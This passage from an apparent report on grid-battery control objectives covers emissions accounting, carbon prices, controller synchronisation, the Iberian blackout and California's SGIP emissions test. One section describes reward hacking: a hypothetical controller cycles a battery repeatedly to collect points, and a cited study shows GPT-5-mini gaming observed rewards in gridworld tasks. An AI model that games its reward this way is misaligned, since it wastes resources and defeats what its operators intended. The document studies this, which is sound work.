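where e_charge and e_discharge are the marginal emissions rates when the battery charges and discharges, and η is the share of energy that it returns. Charging from one gas plant to displace an identical one adds 0.06 tonnes, purely because of the losses. Charging from wind power that the grid would otherwise waste, and displacing gas, saves 0.34 tonnes. The example's emission rates are realistic. *Impact Analysis of Utility-Scale Energy Storage on the ERCOT Grid* (2025) uses 0.92 for coal and 0.44 for efficient gas plants, which would make the increase 0.55 tonnes.

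Eric Hittinger and Inês Azevedo tested whether this happens across the United States in *Bulk Energy Storage Increases United States Electricity System Emissions* (2015). Using grid data from 2009 to 2011 for 20 regions, they modelled storage that bought power when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive, both with and without perfect knowledge of future prices. They also estimated how other power stations would have responded. Storage raised CO2 emissions by 104 to 407 kilograms per megawatt-hour delivered, depending on the region, how the storage operated and the assumptions about carbon intensity. The invented battery adds 659 kilograms per megawatt-hour delivered, which is above that range because it always charges with coal power and displaces gas power.

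Scientific American's *Study Indicates Bulk Energy Storage Would Increase Total U.S. Electricity System Emissions* describes this mechanism, in which storage charges with coal power and displaces gas power when it discharges. Buying only wind power does not necessarily avoid the problem, because if customers would have used that power anyway, another plant has to replace what the battery takes. In Rochester Institute of Technology's *Researchers release findings on energy storage*, Azevedo concluded that an operator who tried to minimise emissions would lose money.

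The American grid has much less coal and far more solar power than it had in 2011, so the old range may no longer apply. More recent evidence from Texas still suggests that batteries can raise emissions. Tierra Climate, a company that manages energy portfolios, combined marginal emissions rates with the 2023 operating records of 65 batteries there, which had 2.3 gigawatts of capacity. According to MCJ's *The Hidden Emissions of Grid-Scale Batteries*, 92% of them raised emissions. Tierra Climate has a commercial interest in running batteries to reduce carbon, so independent confirmation would be useful. A simulation of the Texas grid in *On Locational Marginal Emissions in Electricity Markets* (2026) provides some. With batteries that returned 81% of their energy, charging apparently added slightly more CO2 over the year than discharging saved. That is a much milder result than readers might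 infer from the 92% figure.

Whether storage raises or lowers emissions can depend on where in a country it is. *The Impact of Grid Storage on Balancing Costs and Carbon Emissions* (Nosratabadi, Savelli and colleagues, 2024) examines how storage run for maximum profit would affect emissions in Great Britain's balancing mechanism, the market in which the system operator pays companies to correct imbalances and relieve congested lines. In winter, a 1-megawatt, two-hour lithium-ion battery added 230 kilograms of CO2 per hour in the worst location and saved 71 in the best. Storage let the grid use more renewable energy, but it could also make room for extra demand that gas plants then supplied. *Cycle-resolved explainability of energy storage impacts on whole-system cost and emissions* (Zhang and He, 2026) makes the general point that storage's effect on carbon depends on when and where each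 cycle happens, how long it lasts, what charges the battery and what its output displaces.

Changing a battery's objective can change its effect on emissions. From October to December 2025, Tierra Climate ran a 100-megawatt battery in Texas, leased by a large technology company, primarily to reduce the grid's emissions. Latitude Media's *How to use storage to reduce the grid's emissions* (2026) reports the company's claim that the project avoided as much as 1,444 extra tonnes of CO2 in 90 days, or 16 tonnes a day from a battery that stores 200 megawatt-hours. This is the upper end of an estimate by an interested party, and it depends on what the battery would otherwise have done. Still, it suggests that many batteries raise emissions because of the objectives their owners set, and that the same hardware could lower emissions with a different objective.

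### What a carbon price would fix

An economist might reply that the controller is fine and the prices are wrong. Suppose the government charges every power station p dollars per tonne of CO2, and the power stations add this to their offers. The night price becomes 20 + 0.9p and the evening price becomes 60 + 0.4p. The battery's profit is then

```
0.85 × (60 + 0.4p) − (20 + 0.9p)  =  31 − 0.56p
```

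This reaches zero at the same $55 a tonne. Nobody has to add a carbon term to the controller, or even know what its objective is, as long as the objective includes money, which is a big advantage for a regulator facing secret software. *Tesla Powerwall home energy storage*, by WattTime, a non-profit that supplies emissions data, similarly says that either a carbon signal in the control software or a carbon price would have turned the Texas batteries from a source of emissions into a means of reducing them.

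The carbon price has to be high enough, however. At $30 a tonne, the battery in the example still earns $14 and adds 0.56 tonnes of CO2. Above $55, it stops trading. Above about $118, gas would be so much cheaper than coal that the owner could profit from a cleaner trade, charging the battery from gas at night and displacing coal in the evening. Between $55 and about $118, an expensive battery would stand idle unless it had another use, such as storing surplus wind power.

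A carbon price can also make things worse if it doesn't cover every source. Suppose the coal plant is across a border, where the charge does not apply, and the importing region does not charge for the carbon from imported power. The night price stays at $20, but the evening price rises because the local gas plant has to pay the charge. The battery's profit is now 31 + 0.34p, so a charge of $50 a tonne raises it from $31 to $48, and the battery adds just as much CO2 as before. The same happens when a scheme exempts small generators.

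A carbon price does not cover equipment wear. An owner who will have to replace a worn-out battery has a reason to include wear in the objective. A trading firm that leases the battery for two years has much less reason to, unless the lease limits how often the firm may use it. Neither automatically pays for wear on a neighbour's transformer.

A carbon price also doesn't determine who should get power when there isn't enough. RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if this maximised the grid's performance. A carbon price could strengthen the case for doing so, since those homes need more energy to stay equally warm. Owens describes a slower version of the problem. If a neighbourhood has used little electricity because its access was limited, a program trained on past consumption may predict low demand there, and the utility may then continue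 to underinvest. Neither RAND nor Owens documents an actual case, but the mechanisms are plausible and do not depend on the price of carbon.

### Average and marginal emissions

A utility that wants its battery to reduce emissions has to choose how to measure them. The easiest figure to obtain is the average emissions rate, which is the CO2 the grid emits in an hour divided by the electricity it produces. Grid operators often publish enough data to calculate it. But a battery changes the output of only the marginal plant, which can be very dirty even when the average is low.

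Suppose the controller in the earlier example minimises average emissions and can charge the battery either at 3 a.m. or at noon. At noon, some gas plants must stay on to provide reserves, so the grid throws away solar power it has no room for. Extra demand at noon would use this solar power without adding emissions. In either case, the battery discharges in the evening, when 500 megawatts of wind and 1,500 megawatts of gas are running. The evening average is 0.30 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and the marginal rate is 0.40.

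| Charging time | Plants running (MW) | Average rate (t/MWh) | Marginal rate (t/MWh) | CO2 change calculated from averages (t) | Actual CO2 change (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 800 wind, 200 coal | 0.18 | 0.90 | −0.075 | +0.56 |
| Noon | 600 solar, 900 gas | 0.24 | 0 | −0.015 | −0.34 |

The controller charges at 3 a.m. because the average is lower then. It reports a saving of 0.075 tonnes but actually causes an increase of 0.56 tonnes. Charging at noon would have saved 0.34 tonnes, but the average makes it look like the worse choice. Better optimisation won't help, because the controller has already found the best option under the objective it was given.

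Companies and accountants were still arguing over the right measure in 2025 and 2026. WattTime's *Measuring the Carbon Impact of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) says that companies want a common standard for measuring the effect of large batteries on emissions. It argues that both the measurement and the control signal must use consequential factors, which estimate how an action changes emissions. The most familiar of these is the marginal emissions rate. WattTime has a stake in this argument because it provides marginal emissions data. The paper's case study is a battery in California that Amazon helped to bring about.

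The GHG Protocol, whose rules most large companies use for carbon accounting, held consultations from October 2025. One proposal would have companies match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour in their main accounts. A separate consultation covered methods for estimating how an action changes emissions. The two approaches serve different purposes. If every customer calculates emissions at the grid's average rate, the results add up to the grid's total, which is not true of marginal rates.

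In practice, marginal rates also can't be metered, so an analyst has to estimate which plant would have run if the battery had done something else, and two reasonable models may give different answers. The rates may also leave out slower effects. If many batteries reliably buy power at noon, solar farms earn more and developers may build more of them, but a rate calculated from today's plants will not include those additions.

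These are good reasons to be careful with marginal estimates, but not to control a battery using the average emissions rate. The average doesn't measure how charging at 3 a.m. rather than noon changes emissions. Recent research tries to make marginal estimates more precise. *On Locational Marginal Emissions in Electricity Markets* calculates a separate marginal emissions rate for each point on the network, since a congested line can leave coal as the marginal plant in one town and wind in the next. In its Texas simulation, rates in the east varied enough from hour to hour to give batteries there a significant opportunity to cut emissions. Adding storage also smoothed these swings, so a controller trained on the old pattern would gradually lose that opportunity.

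### Scoring well without doing the job

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave an exact definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let J_true(π) be the total that a policy π can expect on the reward its designers really care about, and J_proxy(π) the total on the reward they use in training. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

```
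J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π)    but    J_true(π′) < J_true(π)
```

Improving the proxy score can make the real result worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the controller may choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, this can be ruled out only in trivial cases, such as when the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Limiting the available policies can help.

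The utility in the last section gave its controller a point for every megawatt-hour that the battery charged while wind supplied most of the grid's power. It intended the controller to store 50 megawatt-hours on a windy night and hold the energy until the evening. But the controller could charge the battery four times in the same night, emptying it back into the grid between charges, and earn 200 points instead of 50. The three extra cycles would waste 22.5 megawatt-hours and wear out the battery without increasing the evening supply. Limiting the battery to one cycle a day would prevent this, but the controller might find another exploit.

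Whether behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on whose goal the reward is supposed to serve. The profit-maximising battery that charged from coal did not hack its owner's reward, because the owner wanted profit. If the city bought the battery to clean up the grid but paid the owner according to profit, the city could fairly say its payment scheme was hackable.

Behaviour very similar to the repeated charging occurs in games. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on simple tasks on a grid of squares. Each task had an observed reward and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini collected points by stepping on and off one square and never went round the track. In a task about watering tomatoes, it scored 13.26 on the observed reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score, which is consistent with improving what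 it observed instead of the plants. Training smaller models directly on the observed reward widened the gap between the two scores. The experiments show that a capable system can easily settle into such a loop, but a game with a few dozen squares is weak evidence of how often this would happen on a power network.

Confirmed cases in energy control are hard to find, and none from a working grid appears to be on the public record. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Its most prominent examples involve quantum optics, physical manipulation tasks and video games. It also explains that a lack of published cases is weak evidence of absence, because researchers usually share such stories informally instead of writing them up. A company that found its battery controller exploiting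 its reward function would have even less reason to publish.

People have exploited the formulas that electricity markets use for payments. In 2013 a trading subsidiary of JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million to settle the US energy regulator's findings that it had designed bids to collect excessive make-whole payments, which cover a power station's costs when the market price does not. The subsidiary neither admitted nor denied the violations. The case did not involve a learned controller, but it shows that grid payment formulas contain loopholes worth a great deal of money. A bidding program trained to maximize revenue could find one without anyone looking for it.

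### When many controllers respond at once

RAND's public summary of its grid simulations, which the first section described, says that performance slipped as more operators used AI. The working paper behind it contains a narrower result. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing mathematical game with two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce. Aggregators, which manage the consumption of many customers, choose how much power to use. The measure of success is overall welfare:

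```
Φ  =  Σ U_a(P_a)  −  Σ C_g(P_g)  −  λ·|demand + losses − generation|
```

U_a is the benefit that aggregator a gets from consumption P_a, and C_g is the cost to generator g of output P_g. The last term is a heavy penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand, and every operator's payoff includes it. At each step the simulation picks one operator at random to revise its choice, unless a communication failure has cut it off. The operator is more likely to choose an action with a high payoff, but occasionally chooses one with a low payoff.

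Tapia and colleagues represented AI in four ways, testing one at a time. Operators with AI could act more often, have fewer communication failures, pick the best action more reliably, or consider more options. Most tests gave the ability to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each kind, and the others gave it to only generators or only aggregators. Each setting had 50 runs of 1,000 steps. Seven settings for each of the four abilities makes about 1,400 runs for the main comparisons, so the "thousands of simulations" in RAND's summary seems high.

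Only the wider choice of options caused the decline. In that test, operators with AI could choose any level of output or consumption, while the others could move only a little from their current level. With one or three AI operators of each kind, overall welfare climbed to about −15,000, close to the best possible value of around zero. With more AI operators, welfare climbed faster, but more runs then fell towards a bad equilibrium of about −4.5 million. One large mistake was often enough to start the fall, because the next operator to move might be the wrong kind to correct it, be unable to change its output far enough, or make another mistake. Operators without AI could make only small mistakes, which others could easily offset.

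"AI" here means little more than freedom to make large moves. Restricting the AI operators to small moves as well made the runs settle at about −970,000, which was stable but clearly worse than the results with a few unrestricted operators. The bad equilibrium also appeared in an attempt to reproduce the original game, which had no added AI and gave every operator all the options. That attempt did not fully reproduce the earlier results, the paper has had no formal peer review, and the model has no lines that can overload or fail. The study is reasonable evidence that large independent moves can destabilise a system, but it doesn't show how many AI operators a real grid can tolerate.

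Controllers can also cause trouble together in a simpler way, by charging cars at the same time, even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose 100 homes share a transformer rated at 400 kilowatts and use a total of 100 kilowatts at night. Sixty of them have electric cars that each need 21 kilowatt-hours by 7 a.m., and each charger draws 7 kilowatts. If the price falls at 11 p.m., every controller that minimises its owner's bill will start then. The cars draw 420 kilowatts, total demand reaches 520, and the transformer is 30% over its limit for three hours. If the cars spread the same charging evenly until 7 a.m., total demand would stay below 260 kilowatts. Every owner would pay the same, provided the low price lasted until morning. Britain requires chargers to wait for a random delay, which is meant to break up such simultaneous starts.

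A carbon signal can synchronise controllers as easily as a price can. Suppose the grid is wasting 40 megawatts of wind power, so the marginal emissions rate is zero, and 10,000 cars receive that signal. If they all start charging, they draw 70 megawatts. Wind supplies the first 40 and a coal plant supplies the other 30, emitting 27 tonnes of CO2 an hour. The zero rate was correct for one additional car, but not for 10,000 charging at once. Two groups of 5,000 could have taken turns and used only wind.

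*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes scenarios in which trading agents herd in a hypothetical smart grid and agents learn to collude without being told to. The scenarios are meant to identify risks and do not report observed behaviour. Transformer overload from synchronised charging is more certain, because it follows from chargers sharing a signal and a transformer with limited capacity, and it would also happen with simple timers.

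### Did AI contribute to the Iberian blackout?

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the blackout as a failure of AI. It says that the grid had "extensive AI integration", that its AI systems gave no early warning, and that their objectives gave too little weight to stability. If this account were right, the blackout would be the most important example of an objective causing harm on a grid.

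The official investigation does not support them. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of a panel of 49 experts led by specialists from two unaffected countries, Austria and Hungary. The panel concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout, chiefly problems with voltage control. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the network. Equipment can tolerate only a limited voltage range, and power stations disconnect to protect themselves when voltage rises too far. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work.

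Several parts of this system failed together. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists the main ones in its briefing:

- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When they reduced their output quickly, they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose.
- Some conventional power stations did not control voltage as the rules required, and missing the target had no financial consequence for them.
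- Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest.
- Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. Many protection settings also departed from requirements or did not suit the needs of the system.

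The final sequence took less than half a minute. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Automatic systems then cut off customers, the standard response to a shortage, but this could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Xiao and colleagues describe a loss of 15 gigawatts in five seconds as the trigger, but the official sequence starts with a loss of about 2 gigawatts in 20 seconds.

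The panel's root-cause analysis lists no AI system or learned controller among the causes. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, also blamed voltage control and not AI, though it had a reason to emphasise the power stations' failings over its own. One of the panel's findings even suggests that faster automatic switching of the shunt reactors might have helped.

Xiao and colleagues don't name an AI system that failed or give evidence of what any such system was built to maximise. They cite a 2022 article for their first statement about the 2025 blackout. The claim that objectives contributed to the collapse is speculation, although the panel's findings don't rule out that some forecasting software performed badly that day.

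The blackout shows how automatic devices can cause harm while operating as they were set to. A generator that disconnects at high voltage protects itself but raises the voltage for every other generator. The panel also found that some plants with no limit on how fast they could change output altered the voltage about as much as a switching operation does. A trading controller could cause the same kind of jump if a sudden price change made it profitable to change output quickly and no constraint prevented it.

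No official investigation is known to have traced a large grid failure to a learned controller. Balkan Green Energy News reports that ENTSO-E investigated a blackout in North Macedonia and attributed it to excessive voltage. Learned controllers are still rare at the centre of a grid, so this record is little evidence of how safe they would be there.

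## California's batteries: an efficiency rule that failed and the emissions test that replaced it

California's Self-Generation Incentive Program (SGIP) pays part of the cost of batteries that electricity customers install on their own premises. The state created the programme in 2001 to ease electricity shortages at times of high demand, and funds it through customers' electricity bills. Since 2009, state law has reserved the money for equipment that reduces greenhouse gas emissions, but for several years the subsidised batteries as a group increased emissions. The state's energy regulator had tried to prevent this with an efficiency rule. When that failed, it adopted a rule based on the batteries' effect on emissions, which did not require it to know what the control software was maximising.

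### The efficiency standard

In 2012 the regulator set a minimum round-trip efficiency, which is the energy a battery gives out divided by the energy it takes in. In 2015 it changed the minimum to an average of 66.5% over ten years. According to Attachment A of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Approving Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Requirements* (2019), a battery that loses 1% of its efficiency each year has to start at 69.6% to meet that average.

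The regulator's staff later described the reasoning in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Self-Generation Incentive Program Greenhouse Gas Staff Proposal* (2018). The Commission had implicitly assumed that retail prices would lead owners to charge when the grid was clean and discharge when it was dirty. The standard then only had to stop energy losses from cancelling the gain. In symbols it was

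```
η  =  Σ d_t / Σ c_t   ≥   0.665
```

where d_t is the energy discharged in interval t and c_t is the energy charged. Adding up the intervals throws away all information about when each one occurred. A battery that only just meets the standard reduces emissions if the plants that charge it emit less than 66.5% as much per megawatt-hour as the plants it displaces, and nothing in the formula makes that happen. The 85%-efficient battery that charged from coal in the previous section would have passed easily. A 60%-efficient battery that charged from surplus solar power and displaced gas would have failed, although it would have cut emissions.

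The programme's other rules didn't fix the problem. Commercial batteries had to complete 130 full cycles a year and home batteries 52, because the programme was not supposed to pay for equipment that sat idle as backup. Owners of systems of 30 kilowatts or more received half the subsidy in advance and the rest over five years, based on how many kilowatt-hours their systems discharged. Each kilowatt-hour earned the same amount whether the battery discharged it at noon, when solar power was plentiful, or at seven in the evening.

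### What the meters showed

The first warning was a November 2016 evaluation, which found that the programme's batteries had added about 74 tonnes of CO2 a year in 2014 and 2015. The Commission considered new operating rules in 2017 but decided against them. As the number of batteries grew, so did the emissions. Commercial batteries added about 726 tonnes in 2016 and 1,436 in 2017, and home batteries added another 116 in 2017.

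These amounts are small for a state the size of California, but they matter because the law required the programme to achieve the opposite, and because the evaluators could show how it had gone wrong. Itron's *2016 SGIP Advanced Energy Storage Impact Evaluation* (2017) covers 716 projects with almost 49 megawatts of capacity, 96% of it at commercial and other non-residential sites. Itron collected meter readings of charging and discharging from a sample that included 259 non-residential projects, and scaled the results up to the whole programme. The data from homes were too poor for a detailed assessment.

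The larger projects had an average efficiency of 74%, well above the standard. The smaller ones averaged only 44%, mostly because they were hardly used. Their cooling and electronics drew a little power all the time, which over a year added up to a large share of the energy they took in. Without this idle consumption, many batteries with an efficiency of 40% to 50% would have reached 60% to 80%. Annual efficiency therefore partly measures how often the owner uses the battery.

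According to staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, however, the evaluations for both years found that projects increased emissions on average regardless of their efficiency. Staff said this was because electricity prices did not peak when the grid was dirtiest, and because many commercial customers had a stronger reason to use their batteries to cut their demand charges instead.

A demand charge is a fee for the highest power a customer draws during the month. Tariff specialists call it non-coincident when it applies at any hour, because the customer's peak need not coincide with the grid's. Suppose a shop's demand peaks at 100 kilowatts at one in the afternoon and the charge is $20 per kilowatt. A battery that holds the peak to 90 kilowatts saves the shop $200 that month. If the software then recharges the battery at six, while gas plants are ramping up for the evening, emissions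 rise even though the software has done what the shop wanted.

Itron's measurements fit this account. The smaller batteries reduced their owners' monthly peaks by an average of 44% of the batteries' rated capacity, and the larger ones by 13%. Nine large projects had tariffs with energy prices that varied by time of day but no demand charge. In summer they discharged mainly between noon and 5 p.m., when their energy prices were high, and in several months they raised their owners' peak demand. Each group closely followed the prices in its own tariffs. Itron's evaluators blamed the missed emissions goal mainly on tariffs that did not match the hours of high marginal emissions.

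Home batteries averaged 38% efficiency in 2017, and owners used them almost entirely for backup. When the batteries did run, they tended to discharge while solar panels were producing and recharge in the early evening. None of the homes studied had a tariff that varied by time of day, so owners had no financial reason to charge or discharge them at other times. The batteries added an average of 30 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of capacity that year.

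### Testing rules on secret software

After a public workshop in November 2017, the Commission set up a working group to find a better rule. An engineering consultancy, Alternative Energy Systems Consulting (AESC), ran the group, which included battery companies and their trade associations, the organisations that administer the subsidy, the state's consumer advocate, non-profits and Commission staff. Between January and June 2018 the group carried out more than 5,000 simulations of batteries under possible rules, varying the equipment, the customers and other conditions.

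Tesla, Advanced Microgrid Systems, Stem, Customer Power Solar and Avalon owned five of the six models in these simulations. The sixth, the Open-Source Energy Storage Model, was new and public. AESC signed non-disclosure agreements so that it could review every run of the companies' models, and it gave the group combined results.

The Commission therefore knew fairly well what the batteries did but had little information about why. It had meter readings from real projects, the public model, and AESC's summary of the private models. Neither the staff proposal nor the decision describes anyone inspecting the companies' objective functions or code. Even a complete set of model runs would not have shown what software controlled customers' batteries, because a company can submit one model to a working group and install different software.

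In the simulations, requiring a cut in emissions worked better than requiring efficiency. When the software received a signal of the grid's marginal emissions, it could often reduce both emissions and the customer's bill. But staff at the California Public Utilities Commission acknowledged that they could not tell how much an emissions rule would cost customers. The group had checked only whether batteries saved customers money. It should have compared those savings with what the same battery would have saved if its owner could ignore emissions, because the difference gives the owner a reason to break the rule.

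A year later, the Commission relied heavily on the public model to justify particular numbers. This is understandable, since anyone who disputed a number could rerun the model. An open imitation of secret software may well be more useful to a regulator than confidential access to the original, although it can only show what a typical battery might do.

### How the emissions test works

In 2018 the legislature passed a law, Senate Bill 700, that told the Commission to ensure that subsidised batteries reduced emissions. The resulting decision, D.19-08-001, applies to new projects whose owners submitted complete applications on or after 1 April 2020. For commercial batteries it abolished the efficiency standard. Each project must instead reduce emissions by at least 5 kilograms of CO2 a year for every kilowatt-hour of rated capacity:

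```
( Σ m_t·d_t − Σ m_t·c_t ) / K   ≥   5
```

Here m_t is the marginal emissions rate in interval t, in kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and K is the battery's rated capacity in kilowatt-hours. The first sum is the CO2 the battery avoids by discharging, and the second is the CO2 it causes by charging. Unlike the efficiency formula, this one depends on when the battery charges and discharges.

A 500-kilowatt-hour battery has to cut emissions by only 2.5 tonnes a year. If it charged only from surplus solar power and displaced gas plants emitting 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, it would reach the target after 13 full cycles, provided the rest of the year's cycles didn't increase emissions overall. The California Public Utilities Commission called the threshold very modest and said it represented a cut of less than 1% compared with having no battery.

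No meter can record a marginal emissions rate, so the Commission's signal infers one from the wholesale price every five minutes. The calculation supposes that a gas plant set the price and asks how efficient that plant must have been:

```
h  =  (electricity price − other running costs) / (gas price + f × carbon price)
m  =  f × h
```

In this simplified form, h is the heat rate, the amount of gas the plant burns per megawatt-hour, and f is the CO2 released per unit of gas. Suppose electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, other running costs are $2 per megawatt-hour, gas costs $4 per gigajoule, burning a gigajoule releases 0.05 tonnes of CO2, and the carbon price is $20 a tonne. Gas and carbon together then cost $5 per gigajoule, so h is 38 divided by 5, or 7.6 gigajoules per megawatt-hour, and m is 0.38 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If the electricity price falls so low that h is zero or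 negative, the signal sets the emissions rate to zero, on the assumption that a renewable plant is marginal. If the price rises to $200, h comes out at 39.6, which is implausibly inefficient for a plant, so the signal caps the heat rate.

This method is reasonable for a grid where gas usually sets the price, but it becomes less reliable when something else does. If a battery sets the evening price by offering its power at $90, the formula still gives the emissions of a hypothetical gas plant that would have charged $90.

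The companies objected mainly to the signal's timing. Tesla wanted the Commission to judge batteries by a forecast made 72 hours ahead, arguing that developers should be judged only on information they could reasonably have had. The California Solar and Storage Association, a trade group, expected many companies to plan each day's operation the day before. The Commission's draft decision used an hour-ahead forecast. WattTime, the utility PG&E and one of the subsidy's administrators objected that this would reward software for following a less accurate number, and that a battery might pass the test when judged by the forecast but raise emissions according to the five-minute data. Most intervals with zero marginal emissions also appeared only in the five-minute data. The Commission adopted the five-minute signal instead, and required the supplier to publish forecasts as well.

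Under the final rules, however, developers report charging and discharging in 15-minute blocks, each of which covers three values of the signal. Auditors therefore can't fully verify the response to the signal that the rules require. Suppose the rates in one block are 0, 0.4 and 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. A controller that does all its charging in the first five minutes adds no emissions, but an auditor who has only the block's total and applies the average rate will count 0.27 kilograms for each kilowatt-hour.

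### What failing costs

A new commercial project receives half its subsidy in advance and half in five annual payments. For each kilogram by which it misses the 5-kilogram target, it permanently loses $1 of that year's payment. The Commission's figures imply an annual payment of about $35 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, because the payment runs out when a project increases emissions by 30 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is 35 short of the target. On that basis:

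| Yearly change in emissions (kg per kWh of capacity) | Annual payment left ($ per kWh of capacity) | Share of whole subsidy kept if repeated for five years |
|---|---|---|
| −5 or lower | 35 | 100% |
| −4 | 34 | 99% |
| 0 | 30 | 93% |
| +10 | 20 | 79% |
| +30 | 0 | 50% |

The Commission said that a project that saved 4 kilograms every year instead of 5 would lose 7.5% of its whole subsidy. That looks like a mistake. The project would lose about 3% of each annual payment, but those payments are only half the subsidy, so it would lose about 1.5% of the whole.

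A controller that includes the subsidy in its objective will price CO2 at $1,000 a tonne while the project is between a 5-kilogram saving and a 30-kilogram increase. Outside that range the price is zero, because the subsidy doesn't reward saving a sixth kilogram or, once the year's payment is lost, penalize further emissions.

Even a penalty of $1,000 a tonne may not outweigh a demand charge. If the shop in the earlier example has a 20-kilowatt-hour battery, it receives an annual payment of about $700, and the penalty cannot exceed that. Cutting its demand charge by $200 a month saves $2,400 a year, so the owner would rather forfeit the payment than stop cutting the peak. But the penalty can make it worthwhile to recharge at a cleaner time, as long as the battery will still be full for the next peak.

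The target applies for ten years, but the payments last only five. In the last five years, the subsidy's administrators judge all of a developer's projects as a single fleet. They can normally suspend a developer from applying for new subsidies, but the Commission expected applications to end around the start of 2026, after which suspension would no longer deter anyone. It declined to adopt fines because it decided that nobody had examined them thoroughly enough. The only remaining pressure on developers was publicity, through a list of each developer's emissions in the annual evaluation. Several trade groups and companies had opposed an earlier plan to rank developers publicly, while PG&E argued that Californians would want to know which battery vendors were helping to meet the state's climate goals.

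Tesla also pointed out that a project's developer may not control the battery's daily operation. Making developers responsible for emissions could discourage them from taking on projects where another company runs the software. The Commission replied that the administrators could act against any responsible participant with whom they had a relationship. That helps if the software company has joined the programme, but not necessarily if it is only a contractor.

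### The argument over the threshold

Tesla, the trade associations and one of the subsidy's administrators, the Center for Sustainable Energy, wanted the threshold to be zero. They argued that a project that saved 3 kilograms had met the law's requirement to reduce emissions, and that penalizing it would discourage people from installing batteries. The Center strongly supported the penalty itself, but Tesla, Stem and the solar and storage association opposed it. The association said that $1,000 a tonne was many times the highest carbon price in other policies. The same three opponents blamed non-coincident demand charges for much of the difficulty, a fair complaint because the Commission itself had approved the tariffs that imposed them.

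PG&E wanted a threshold of 10 kilograms, rising by 5 a year. It pointed out that the average saving in the working group's modelling was 8.1 kilograms and that customers were typically getting 40% of their costs paid. The Commission's staff had also started out stricter, proposing 25 kilograms in one passage of their first draft and 10 in another.

The Commission chose 5 kilograms mainly because half of the commercial runs in the public model had reached it without significantly reducing the customer's bill savings. It expected new commercial tariffs to raise that proportion. It said ordinary carbon prices were irrelevant to the penalty, because participation was voluntary and a smaller one would not change behaviour.

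The industry was probably right about the wording of the law, which requires a reduction but does not specify its size. A threshold above zero is still sensible because the reduction is an estimate. If the signal is slightly wrong, a battery that appears to cut emissions by 1 kilogram may actually increase them.

The Commission kept one of its old rules, a minimum number of cycles a year, but lowered it from 130 to 104, or two a week. Tesla had warned that a battery might meet its emissions target in 100 summer cycles and then have to perform 30 more in winter, when emissions differ less between the grid's clean and dirty hours. Those extra cycles would undo some of the savings. The Commission lowered the minimum even though it found no data to support this warning.

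### Homes and older projects

To qualify its owner for a subsidy, a new home battery must return at least 85% of its energy in a single cycle, a test that leaves out long idle periods. The home must also use a tariff with a peak period that starts at 4 p.m. or later and a summer peak price at least 1.69 times the off-peak price, if one is available. Customers with no such tariff can instead qualify with a battery that charges only from their own solar panels or supplies only their own home, provided that only the manufacturer can change those settings. Low-income customers on a discount scheme have more choice of tariff.

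In the public model, every home battery that met the efficiency and tariff conditions reduced emissions, and staff had proposed no further checks. The California Public Utilities Commission rejected that proposal because earlier home batteries had increased emissions and it wanted to know whether the model's predictions would hold in practice. It told evaluators to measure a sample from each developer every year. If a developer's fleet raises emissions for two six-month periods in a row, the administrators must suspend the developer from new subsidies for at least six months.

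Commercial projects that had applied before April 2020 could keep to the old efficiency standard, move to a tariff or payment scheme better suited to the grid, or show that their developer's fleet did not increase emissions. A developer that made no choice stayed under the efficiency standard, which had already failed. The penalties for these projects did not include suspension or expulsion. For older home batteries, the Commission required each fleet to reduce emissions but did not enforce the requirement.

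There were decent reasons for this leniency. The companies had installed the batteries under other rules, and the Commission had never warned them that evaluation results might lead to new ones. Staff also estimated that full enforcement for older projects would cost about $250 per tonne of CO2 avoided. Still, the Commission treated all three commercial options as ways of reducing emissions, although it had evidence that the first did not reduce them.

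### Results up to 2023

Verdant Associates' *2023 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (2025) reports that home batteries first reduced emissions in 2019, by 4.3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of capacity, and that their savings grew every year, reaching 17.3 kilograms in 2023. Commercial batteries were still raising emissions in 2020, but saved 2.6 kilograms in 2021, 3.5 in 2022 and 5.1 in 2023. The programme's batteries saved a total of 19,094 tonnes of CO2 in 2023. Verdant had data from 2,077 home systems (5% of all home systems) and 1,211 commercial systems (78%).

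The averages conceal large differences between groups:

| Type of battery, 2023 | Change in emissions (kg per kWh of capacity) |
|---|---|
| Home, charging from its own solar panels | −19 |
| Home, with solar panels but charging overnight | +2 |
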